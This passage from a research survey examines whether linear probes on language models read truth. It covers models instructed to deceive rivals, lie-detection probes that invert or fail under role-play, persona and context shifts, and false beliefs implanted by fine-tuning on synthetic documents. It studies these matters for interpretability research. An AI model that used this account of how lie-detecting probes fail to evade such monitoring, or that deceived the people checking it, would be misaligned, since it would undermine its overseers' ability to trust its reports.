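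In Jayabahu's deceptive Gemma model, the probe trained on conversations with allies inverted on conversations with rivals, but the probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 with rivals. The activations therefore contained the true bit in conversations with rivals. The second probe also can't have been only adding together the prescribed answer and the listener's identity, because predicting the true bit would require opposite weights on the prescribed answer for allies and rivals.

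Whether an ally-trained probe inverts depends on the layer and the model. In the deceptive Gemma model, these probes decoded the true bit perfectly at earlier layers and inverted only at later layers. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the final layer.

Retraining the probe for each condition can create a misleading pattern. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the representation of truth. A single probe trained on a reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them.

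Mixed training resolves only the conflicts in the training data. Jayabahu took probes trained on both allies and rivals, with the bit stated in the prompt, and applied them to his queue task, where the model had to infer the bit. In one Gemma model, the original probes' score with rivals fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on the queue task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The original probes may have been reading a stored copy of the stated bit, which the queue task doesn't provide.

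### When context rotates a direction

The instructions given to a model can also change which direction separates true from false. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to answer honestly or to lie about the same statements. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction for each condition. The two directions were nearly parallel once true and false statements had separated. They began to diverge around layer 9, passed through a right angle and ended up almost opposite. Linear probes trained within each condition could still separate true from false, so the activations still contained that information.

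A late-layer probe trained on honest answers would therefore tend to invert on lies. But truth itself need not have rotated. Suppose one fixed number in the activation tracks truth and another tracks the answer the model is about to give. If true and false statements differ by t on the first number and a on the second, the honest direction is (t, a). When the model lies, its answers are reversed, so the direction becomes (t, −a). The cosine similarity between the two is

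(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

This is 1 when a is 0, 0 when a equals t, and −0.8 when a is three times t. If the upcoming answer becomes more prominent from layer to layer, the directions will seem to rotate steadily even though neither feature moves. Yang and colleagues kept only trials where the model followed its instruction, so truth and answer were always opposites in the lying condition. A probe that read only the truth number would work in both conditions, so the failure would again come from a badly placed probe.

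The same drift appeared in a task without lies, where the model had to report whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. This suggests that the drift reflects how models turn information into an answer and is not specific to deception.

Adding a relevant passage to the prompt can also change the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the directions with and without such a passage. They were closest in the middle layers but never fully aligned, and passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training moved them further apart. Adding a passage also generally widened the gap between true and false statements. A probe trained without passages could therefore do worse on prompts that include them, even though true and false statements are generally further apart there.

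Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tried to make a probe robust to such changes. When they told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, their original probe inverted, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included. They then tested it during role-play conversations, including one in which the model describes the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions but inverted on questions about the topic of the conversation, so the opposite-day training had not protected it from the effects of role-play. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing.

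### When statements stop looking like training text

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue that truth representations themselves break down when statements look unfamiliar. They altered statements by adding typos, inserting punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, using the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, translating them into French and Spanish, and negating them. They trained and tested each probe on text altered in the same way, so a probe's failure to transfer from one kind of text to another can't explain their results.

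They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is one in ten.

On simple statements in their original form, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for small neural networks. The decline was steeper, at −0.64, when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was correct and used the probabilities of its two possible answers. Across models, the neural-network slopes ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model's slope may be steep partly because of how it is measured. If altering the text raises perplexity less in a larger model, the same loss of AUROC produces a steeper slope.

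Two alterations didn't fit the general pattern. Negation didn't affect the probes' scores, which suggests that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated statements came from their probes rather than from a lack of information. Translation lowered scores more than perplexity would predict, since the translated text was no more surprising to the model.

These results don't show that the model lacks the facts, because probes could separate the same statements before the changes. Haller and colleagues also found that scores declined at least as steeply on exam questions the model answered correctly in their original form (a slope of −0.67) as on all questions (−0.53). The losses therefore don't come mainly from facts the model never learned. More plausibly, the altered text makes it harder for the model to use what it knows.

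That difficulty may not be specific to truth. Typos and stray punctuation make words harder to identify, and judging truth often depends on getting one name or number exactly right. A general loss of reading ability could therefore produce a resource artifact, lowering truth scores while barely affecting an easier judgement, such as whether a sentence is about animals. The fall in the model's own judgements also fits this explanation. Haller and colleagues didn't test a second concept, so their results can't show that truth is unusually fragile. Researchers could add probes for other concepts, matched for difficulty on the original text, and see whether they decline at the same rate.

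The statements themselves may also lose information. For example, a typo can turn 1945 into 1946, which makes a true statement false but leaves its label unchanged. This lowers the best possible score, and Garg's comparison of probe scores with a ceiling would account for that. Having people read the altered statements could give a rough estimate of the ceiling.

The choice of layer could also explain part of the decline. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to process garbled words, so the researchers could check whether truth becomes readable in later layers.

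## Ablation and erasure as lesions

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Researchers can remove part of an activation and see whether a behaviour fails (ablation or erasure), or add something and see whether the behaviour changes (steering). Ablation is the closest thing to a brain lesion in a language model, but neuropsychologists relied on assumptions about brain damage that only partly hold for models.

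### Removing and adding a direction

To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of each activation that lies along it. If v is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v is the score that a probe with weights v would give. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8).

1. The score is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.
2. The part along v is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08).
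3. Subtracting it leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of 0.

Every activation scores 0 after this edit, so the probe can no longer distinguish them. Steering uses h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (4.2, 2.6), and its score rises from 2.6 to 4.6. Steering raises every score by the same amount, so the differences between scores remain.

If a probe mixes two concepts, ablating its direction affects both. In the Paris example, the equal-weights probe mixes truth with likelihood. Ablating its direction changes the activations for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" to (0, 0) but leaves those for the two negated statements unchanged. If the model then misjudged the plain statements, the result wouldn't show whether it had relied on truth or on likelihood, because the ablation removed both from their activations.

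Later layers can also write a direction back after ablation removes it from an earlier layer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore removes the capitulation direction at three points in every layer.

Because any edit might disrupt a model, researchers often remove a random direction for comparison. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) made this comparison for a direction linked to derailed responses. Removing that direction cut the number of derailed responses from 21 in 50 to 9, while removing a random one left 19. The random edit still changed the wording of 42 responses, but it is a weak control because activations vary much less along most random directions than along the ones probes find. Removing an unrelated direction with equally large variation would be a fairer comparison.

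### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether BERT, an early language model, uses the grammatical information that probes can read from it. To remove a property such as part of speech, they repeatedly trained a linear probe and projected out the directions it used, until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

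Probes were 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at word prediction, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much BERT's word prediction depended on it.

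These experiments let BERT see the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was so high. With the word hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly in its normal task.

The method also damaged the activations heavily. To remove dependency labels, which describe each word's grammatical role, it removed 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with more precise ones. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each edit, compared with 94.1% without any edit.

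| Information removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Basic parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so those two results gave no evidence that BERT uses the property. After LEACE, the accuracy of new probes for dependency labels was nearly as low as after the original method (14% against 10%), but word prediction accuracy fell by only 7 points instead of 85. BERT seems to use these properties, but most of the loss under the original method came from damage to other information.

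### Marks and Tegmark's truth directions

To test whether LLaMA-2 models use truth directions, Marks and Tegmark gave them two examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a Spanish–English translation followed by "This statement is:". They had already found that the activations at the end of a statement influence the model's answer, so they shifted those activations along a probe's direction, far enough for the probe to score the average false statement like the average true one.

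They measured the effect using D, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE":

effect = (D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.36 for edited false ones, the effect is (0.36 + 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.8. An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means the model labeled the edited false statements true as confidently as it did the true ones. The directions tested came either from ordinary probe training or from subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

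| Training data | 13B, ordinary | 13B, mean difference | 70B, ordinary | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities, plain | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| cities, plain and negated | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Ordinary and mean-difference truth probes classified the translations about equally well, but shifting activations along the mean-difference directions had much larger effects in the 13B model. Part of that difference may come from the length of the shift. When both probes are trained on the same data, the rule for setting the length gives the ordinary probe a shorter shift whenever their directions differ. Testing both directions with shifts of equal length, at several lengths, would show how much the direction itself matters.

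The bottom row is a bigger problem for the claim that the models use truth. The mean-difference direction for likelihood had an effect of 0.70, although its training data contained no true or false statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because truth and likelihood almost coincide in plain translations. Some of their truth directions did better in this test, but others did worse. In the 70B model, the mean-difference direction from plain city statements had an effect of 0.58, against 0.68 for likelihood. Truth directions did clearly better when the researchers made the 70B model treat true statements as false, with mean-difference effects of at least 0.89 against 0.27 for likelihood. Even so, experiments on these statements alone can't show how much of the effect came from truth.

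### Directions that read well and steer badly

Later studies found larger gaps between reading and steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that separated questions about real and invented things with an AUROC of 1. Adding it made the model refuse fewer questions about invented things and make up more answers, the opposite of the expected effect. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. In 25 cases where the model had suppressed the right answer, ablating the probe's direction never restored it, whereas ablating a direction tied to the wrong word restored it in 11.

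The effect of intervening on a direction may depend on the kind of behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction could control whether a model began a refusal, but that pushing along a correctness direction had no comparable effect. Its explanation is that a model can always produce a refusal, while a correct answer requires a particular fact that a single direction can't supply.

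Some failures to steer are uninformative because of how the model behaved before steering. Jayabahu steered his deceptive Gemma model along the direction that had decoded the secret bit perfectly, and the model told rivals the truth in none of 1,000 conversations at each strength. But it hadn't told them the truth before steering either, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truth-telling. The steering strengths were also small, at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation.

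*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more truthful, while steering along the general direction made it less truthful. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy reduced truthfulness even more. Steering along a direction the model doesn't use should have no effect, so these results don't show that the general direction is unused. The model might use it in a different way, or steering might have disrupted something else.

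### What neuropsychologists assumed about damage

Neuropsychologists assumed that the mind has separable components, that damage removes components but adds none, and that every healthy person has the same components. Davies explains that the last assumption also justifies averaging results from healthy people. It doesn't justify averaging results from patients, because even patients with the same diagnosis may have different damage.

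Models remove much of this difficulty. A researcher can make the same edit to identical copies of a model, undo it, and try a slightly larger one, which no clinic can do with patients. Because the copies are identical, the assumption of a shared architecture holds within one model, but it may fail between models. For example, Von Klinski and colleagues' probes often gave opposite results on Llama and Gemma.

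Researchers can ablate any direction or group of neurons, whether or not it corresponds to a working part of the model, so ablating precisely doesn't make the model's components separable.

The assumption that damage only subtracts is more complicated. A patient may learn a new way to do a task after an injury, as DY did when he began recognising people by single features. Davies points out that this needn't violate the assumption, because the patient may be using intact components in a new way. Language models can also compensate, but without learning. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, the effect of another layer increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this across model families and sizes, though the compensation was usually incomplete.

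Suppose part A adds 2 points to the score of the right answer. Part B adds nothing while A works, but adds 1.5 when A is missing.

| Parts removed | From A | From B | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | – |
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing A or B alone makes each look unimportant, although together they supply the whole score. If a second task relied on A but had no backup for it, removing A would produce a dissociation between the tasks even though both normally depend on A equally.

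*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the main circuit and then checking which components have become important in its absence. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation is a fixed response built into the intact model, and that common kinds of ablation trigger it to different degrees. If so, testing the same edit at several strengths would reveal more than a single complete removal.

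### Activations a model never produces

An edit can also put a model into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and a researcher combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1). Both originals lie on the circle, but the result, (1, 1), lies outside it, about 1.41 from the centre.

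That can matter because a later neuron might switch on only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. Inside the circle the sum never exceeds 1.42, so the neuron stays off for every real text, but it switches on at (1, 1). If it pushes the model towards the answer the researcher predicted, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the model never normally uses.

Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods and found that each produced activations unlike the natural ones. They don't think this is always harmful, because the difference may not affect later layers. Projecting out a direction v can also produce unnatural activations. If natural activations score between 4 and 6 along v, projection sets the score to 0, which is outside that range. Setting every score to the average, 5, also removes the differences along v but keeps the score in its normal range.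 The combination of that score with the activation's other components may still be unusual.

### Separate features with overlapping effects

Even if two concepts have separate representations, changing one may affect the other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences generated from a grammar, so that they knew every sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also control how strongly two of these were correlated, for example by making most science sentences positive.

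One study used probes and sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a list of numbers called features, most of which are zero for any text. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept. The probes recovered the concepts best, and their performance held up until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed about 0.5. Most autoencoder features responded to a single concept, though each concept was spread over many features.

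The researchers then steered one feature at a time, setting it to five times its highest value in the training data, and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts had changed. They distinguished two properties:

- Concepts are independent if steering one leaves the other unchanged.
- Features are disjoint if steering both has the same effect as adding up their separate effects.

Suppose steering a "science" feature raises the science probe's output by 2, steering a "positive" feature raises it by 0.5, and steering both raises it by 2.5. The features are disjoint because their effects add, but the concepts aren't independent because the "positive" feature changed the science probe's output.

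In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, adding the separate effects of steering predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. But steering was not selective. They measured selectivity as a feature's effect on its own concept divided by its total effect on the others, and the average was between 0.25 and 0.62. At 0.30, the effects on other concepts add up to more than three times the intended effect. Average selectivity was low even when the concepts had been nearly uncorrelated in training.

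Disjointness in this sense is also weaker evidence of separate representations than it sounds, because in a purely linear system the effects of any two edits add up, even if both edits are along the same direction. The abstract of the version published at a 2026 conference describes the result more cautiously, as "a near absence of interaction effects". The steering was also extreme, so some side effects may come from activations the models never normally produce.

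Finding that a probe's truth direction is at right angles to a likelihood direction wouldn't show that a model's outputs about truth and likelihood can change independently. To test that, researchers would have to steer along each direction and measure the effect on both kinds of output.

### Artificial aphasias and damaged brain predictors

Several groups in 2026 borrowed directly from neuropsychology. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about a billion parameters each and looked for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Each lesion zeroed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the weights in one component of one layer. Another language model checked 112,426 of the resulting outputs for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning and repeated phrases.

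Damage to attention components caused at least one symptom in 56.8% of outputs, close to the 59.4% for damage to feed-forward components, the small networks that process each token separately. Feed-forward damage led to more text that was vague or off-topic, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and word forms.

This looks like a double dissociation, but the differences were a few percentage points at most. Roll and colleagues found that the contrast remained when they compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so a difference in severity is a less likely explanation, though they acknowledge that the matching was imperfect. The damaged models also didn't resemble people with aphasia very closely. Repetition loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the patients', while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the models' outputs and 45.2%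 of the patients'.

Single-layer lesions produced no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion parameters. Other layers may have compensated, or the lesions may have had too little effect to detect because one layer is a smaller part of a larger model.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), Cui, Sun and colleagues used lesions to study how models predict brain activity. They used the activations of six multilingual models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. In each model, they identified parameters important for all three languages and others especially important for one. They then set the most important 1% of each group to zero.

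Damaging the parameters shared across languages reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%. Damaging the parameters for one language had smaller effects, which tended to be largest for people listening to that language. Damaging the English or French parameters also affected predictions for listeners of the other language more than for Chinese listeners.

The shared lesion removed far more than what was relevant to the brain. In one model, it raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.79 million, so the model could no longer predict text. Removing the same number of random parameters controls for the size of the edit but not for the harm it does. Cui and colleagues recognise this and call for graded lesions and for controls that reduce the model's general performance by the same amount. The selective effects of the language-specific lesions are more informative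 because those lesions left the models largely working.

### One success in 300 tests

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied much stricter standards to a similar question. Jia removed information such as how surprising each word was or where syntactic boundaries fell from the features of six small language models. If that information mattered specifically, removing it should have harmed predictions of the matching brain signals more than predictions of others. One of the 300 tests for a double dissociation passed.

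One double dissociation in 300 tests is about what chance could produce. Suppose each test required two independent results, each with a 5% probability of a false alarm. Both would be false alarms with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so 300 tests would produce 0.75 false double dissociations on average. The probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.9975³⁰⁰, or about 53%. This is only a rough guide, because Jia's tests share data and so aren't independent.

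Jia doesn't count the one success as evidence, because it failed his other requirements. None of his 146 combined results met all his requirements, and controls such as shuffled or random features could explain the apparent successes. A simulated signal did pass, so the requirements can be met. But he removed information from the features used to predict brain activity and left the language models intact, so the study provides little evidence about how those models work.

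The simplest correction for multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 300 tests, 0.05 becomes about 0.00017. A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of discoveries that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 times its rank divided by 300. The tenth smallest, for example, would have to be no larger than about 0.0017. All results up to the last one that meets its threshold count as discoveries.

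Neither method helps if researchers don't report everything they tried. They can avoid this problem by choosing the layer and strength of an ablation on half of the statements and testing only that choice on the other half.

### A crossover between matched ablations

No study described here has produced a double dissociation between truth and a named correlate by damaging a model. An experiment could test for one by ablating a truth direction and a likelihood direction separately, then measuring how well the model judges whether statements are true and how well it chooses the likelier of two endings for a text. The invented results below show a crossover, with the strength of each ablation adjusted so that both harm an unrelated task equally.

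| Edit | Unrelated task | Judging truth | Choosing the likelier ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Ablate truth direction | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Ablate likelihood direction | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

If the differences were reliable, the crossover would rule out the possibility that one edit only did more of the same damage than the other. The matching would make it less likely that one of the edits had disrupted the whole model. Researchers could then conclude that judging truth depends more on what the first edit removed, and choosing an ending depends more on what the second removed.

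Researchers couldn't conclude that the model has a truth module and a likelihood module, since both tasks might use the same parts to different degrees. They also wouldn't know that the first direction represents truth. It might represent what people commonly believe, which they could test with statements on which popular opinion is wrong. Or it might represent the model's tendency to answer "TRUE", which they could test by replacing the answers with arbitrary letters.

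Even if no crossover appears, the two tasks might depend on different information. Backup components could have preserved one of the scores, or the probe's direction might not capture the information the model uses. Researchers could check for backups by disabling the components that respond to the ablation and then repeating it.

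## From a dissociation to the claim that a probe encodes truth

Nobody has yet run that ablation experiment, so the case that a probe reads truth rests mostly on its scores:

1. The probe separates true statements from false ones.
2. It still does so when the test items set truth against named correlates, such as likelihood and compliance.
3. Therefore, the probe reads truth.

The conclusion also needs the premise that no unnamed correlate would have produced the same scores. There is good reason to doubt this premise, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder sets but failed their shared-persona test. Someone who defends the argument as an inference to the best explanation doesn't have to prove the premise, but does have to say how probable it is.

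### How far a passed test moves the odds

Suppose a probe separates true statements from false ones, and we think it equally likely to track truth, likelihood, compliance or some unknown correlate. It then passes the tests in step 2. All the numbers below are invented.

| What the probe reads | Probability before | Chance of passing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
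| Likelihood | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| Compliance | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| Unknown correlate | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.33 |

The products sum to 0.375, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Truth's chance of passing is below 1 because a change of format can make even a good probe fail. The unknown correlate's chance of passing is 0.5 because nobody designed the tests to catch it.

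Passing the test multiplies the odds of truth against likelihood by 18, but it multiplies the odds of truth against the unknown correlate by only 1.8. The result therefore depends heavily on how probable an unknown correlate seemed before the test. In the next table, the other three explanations share the remaining probability equally.

| Unknown correlate, before | Truth, before | Truth, after | Unknown correlate, after |
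|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

Truth ends up more probable than not only if the unknown correlate starts below about 0.35.

More tests of the same kind may add little, because "unknown correlate" covers many possibilities, and the ones that pass one test will tend to pass the next. If each pass multiplied the odds by 1.8, six passes would make truth 34 times as probable as the unknown correlate, but later passes multiply the odds by less. Suppose half of the unknown correlate's 0.25 probability belongs to correlates that pass 90% of the time, as truth does, and half to correlates that pass 10% of the time. The average chance of passing is still 0.5, so truth stands at 0.60 after one pass. A second pass raises it to 0.66, but further passes can't raise it above 0.67, because truth remains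 twice as probable as the correlates that behave like it. Raising it further would take a different kind of test that those correlates would fail.

### Why labels can't supply the missing premise

Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that such tests are hard to build because a probe learns to predict labels, and people can reliably label only settled statements. This excludes statements such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", and the truths that remain are usually also widely believed. If some labels are wrong, a probe that tracks common belief might even score higher than one that tracks truth.

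Some researchers have tried to do without labels. Contrast-consistent search, a method introduced by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022, trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation, without saying which is true. If the probe gives the two sentences probabilities p and q, training tries to minimise

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe for giving every sentence 0.5. A probe that gives 1 to the true sentence in each pair and 0 to the false one gets a perfect total of 0. So does a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one, regardless of which sentence is true.

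When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA-30B, their linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but were only 53% to 56% accurate, on a measure where 50% is the lowest possible score. Some of their neural-network probes learned to tell plain sentences from negated ones, even after a processing step meant to hide that difference. Other properties can also satisfy the coherence condition. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it isn't, equals 1, so coherence can rule out some alternatives to truth but not all of them.

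### Truth, belief and context

"The probe reads truth" can also mean three different things. The probe might track what is true in the world, what the model believes is true, or what the current persona or context treats as true. These agree for most statements, but the table below shows cases where they differ. The table assumes that a model playing Darwin keeps its modern beliefs, and that training on false documents can change what a model believes.

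| Model | Statement | True in the world | Model takes it as true | Context treats it as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Assistant playing Darwin | A substance called the aether transmits light | no | no | yes |
| Model trained on false baking documents | Cakes usually bake at 450°F | no | yes | yes |
| The same model playing a traditional baker | Cakes usually bake at 350°F | yes | no | yes |

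Von Klinski and colleagues' persona test separates context from both truth and the model's belief. But truth and the model's belief agree on every question in the test, so it can't separate those two from each other.

Training a model on falsehoods can separate what it believes from what is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, such as articles and textbook pages, that treated the claim as fact. In tests with linear probes, the model often represented the claim much as it represented genuine knowledge. When the researchers only put the claim in a prompt, the model used it in its answers but still represented it differently from genuine knowledge. A probe with this pattern tracks something closer to the model's belief than to truth or context.

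Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found a similar effect with a single fixed probe. They trained four copies of Qwen3-32B, each on documents that gave a different account of why most people use chatbots. The four accounts were that people want to help others, exploit others, advance themselves or just finish a task. They then applied a truth direction from the original model, fitted on statements about cities and translations, to each copy. In every copy, the account it was trained on scored as truer than the other three. The accounts contradict each other, so the direction can't have tracked truth in all four copies.

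The effect held for negated claims, so the direction was probably not just detecting familiar words. But training a model on a claim probably makes it assign a higher probability to the claim's text and a lower one to its negation, so a probe that tracks text likelihood could have given the same result.

A model's belief can also depend on how someone asks. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

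In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied belief using only models' answers to 16 related questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. For the most capable models, one latent number per case predicted held-out answers well, and adding a second did not detectably improve the predictions. This is a good reason to talk about a model's degree of belief. But when two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities they stated depended on which reasoning preceded them. Some of what looks like a model's belief is therefore specific to a particular conversation.

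The same prompt can also have different effects on different models. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag. To see whether a model registered a fact as false, they translated its middle-layer activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared far more often for the original model than for the trained one. The trained model may have accepted the new facts as knowledge, or it may have learned not to represent doubt about anything in the tag.

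### Playing a part without believing it

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines whether acting as someone changes what a model takes to be true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black gave models 15 historical personas, including Darwin. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

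They compared several ways of creating a persona, from a system prompt to Open Character Training. The latter trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, makes a model harmful in many other ways. Their scale sets the average probe score for false statements at 0 and for true statements at 1. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

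| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defends false claims when challenged | Reasons from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first model spoke convincingly in character, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when told that many experts disagreed. Its probe scores barely moved, so the probe followed the persona much less than the model's answers did. The bottom row has a higher probe score than the middle row but a lower rate of defending claims. The difference of about six points is too small to be reliable evidence of a reversed association, and the two rows use different claims. The probe result for emergent misalignment comes from claims such as denials of historical atrocities.

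The researchers worry that their probes track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and one of their results adds to that worry. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the statements the personas would have believed scored 0.43. Fine-tuning had raised them by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38. All of them were false, yet even before fine-tuning the probe placed them more than a third of the way towards the true statements. It may have been responding to how plausible they sound. Harmful training could likewise have raised the likelihood the model assigns to text denying atrocities without changing any belief.

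The researchers report that the probe's scores helped predict which claims a fine-tuned model would defend, and they offer this as evidence that the probe measures something relevant to belief. The rate at which the model defended claims rose from about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below the average to 27% for those scoring one standard deviation above it. But the correlation was only 0.21, and plausible claims might also be easier for a model to defend.

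### Coherence when a premise is false

If a probe reads a model's beliefs, its score for one statement should depend sensibly on the other statements in the context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* with pairs such as "Four children are playing in some water" (the premise) and "The children are wet" (the hypothesis). The prompt called the premise either correct or incorrect. Some pairs described pictures the model couldn't see, and others came from school science questions. The table shows the average probability that linear probes on Llama-2-7B gave to hypotheses that follow from their premises.

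| Premise | Picture descriptions | School science |
|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Called incorrect | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Absent | 0.51 | 0.50 |

There are two coherent ways to treat a premise that the prompt calls incorrect. A model that trusts the label should be no more confident in the hypothesis than it was without the premise. A model that relies on its own judgement of the premise should give the same score as when the prompt calls it correct. Schouten and colleagues measured how far the probes departed from each pattern. When the premises described pictures, the label had little effect on the probes' scores. The model's own judgement can't explain this, since it had no picture to check, but a rejected description may still hint at what a picture shows. When the premises were scientific statements, which the model could have recognised as true, the scores were closer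 to the pattern for trusting the label. Instruction training moved the scores further toward that pattern in the later layers of OLMo-7B, one of the models tested.

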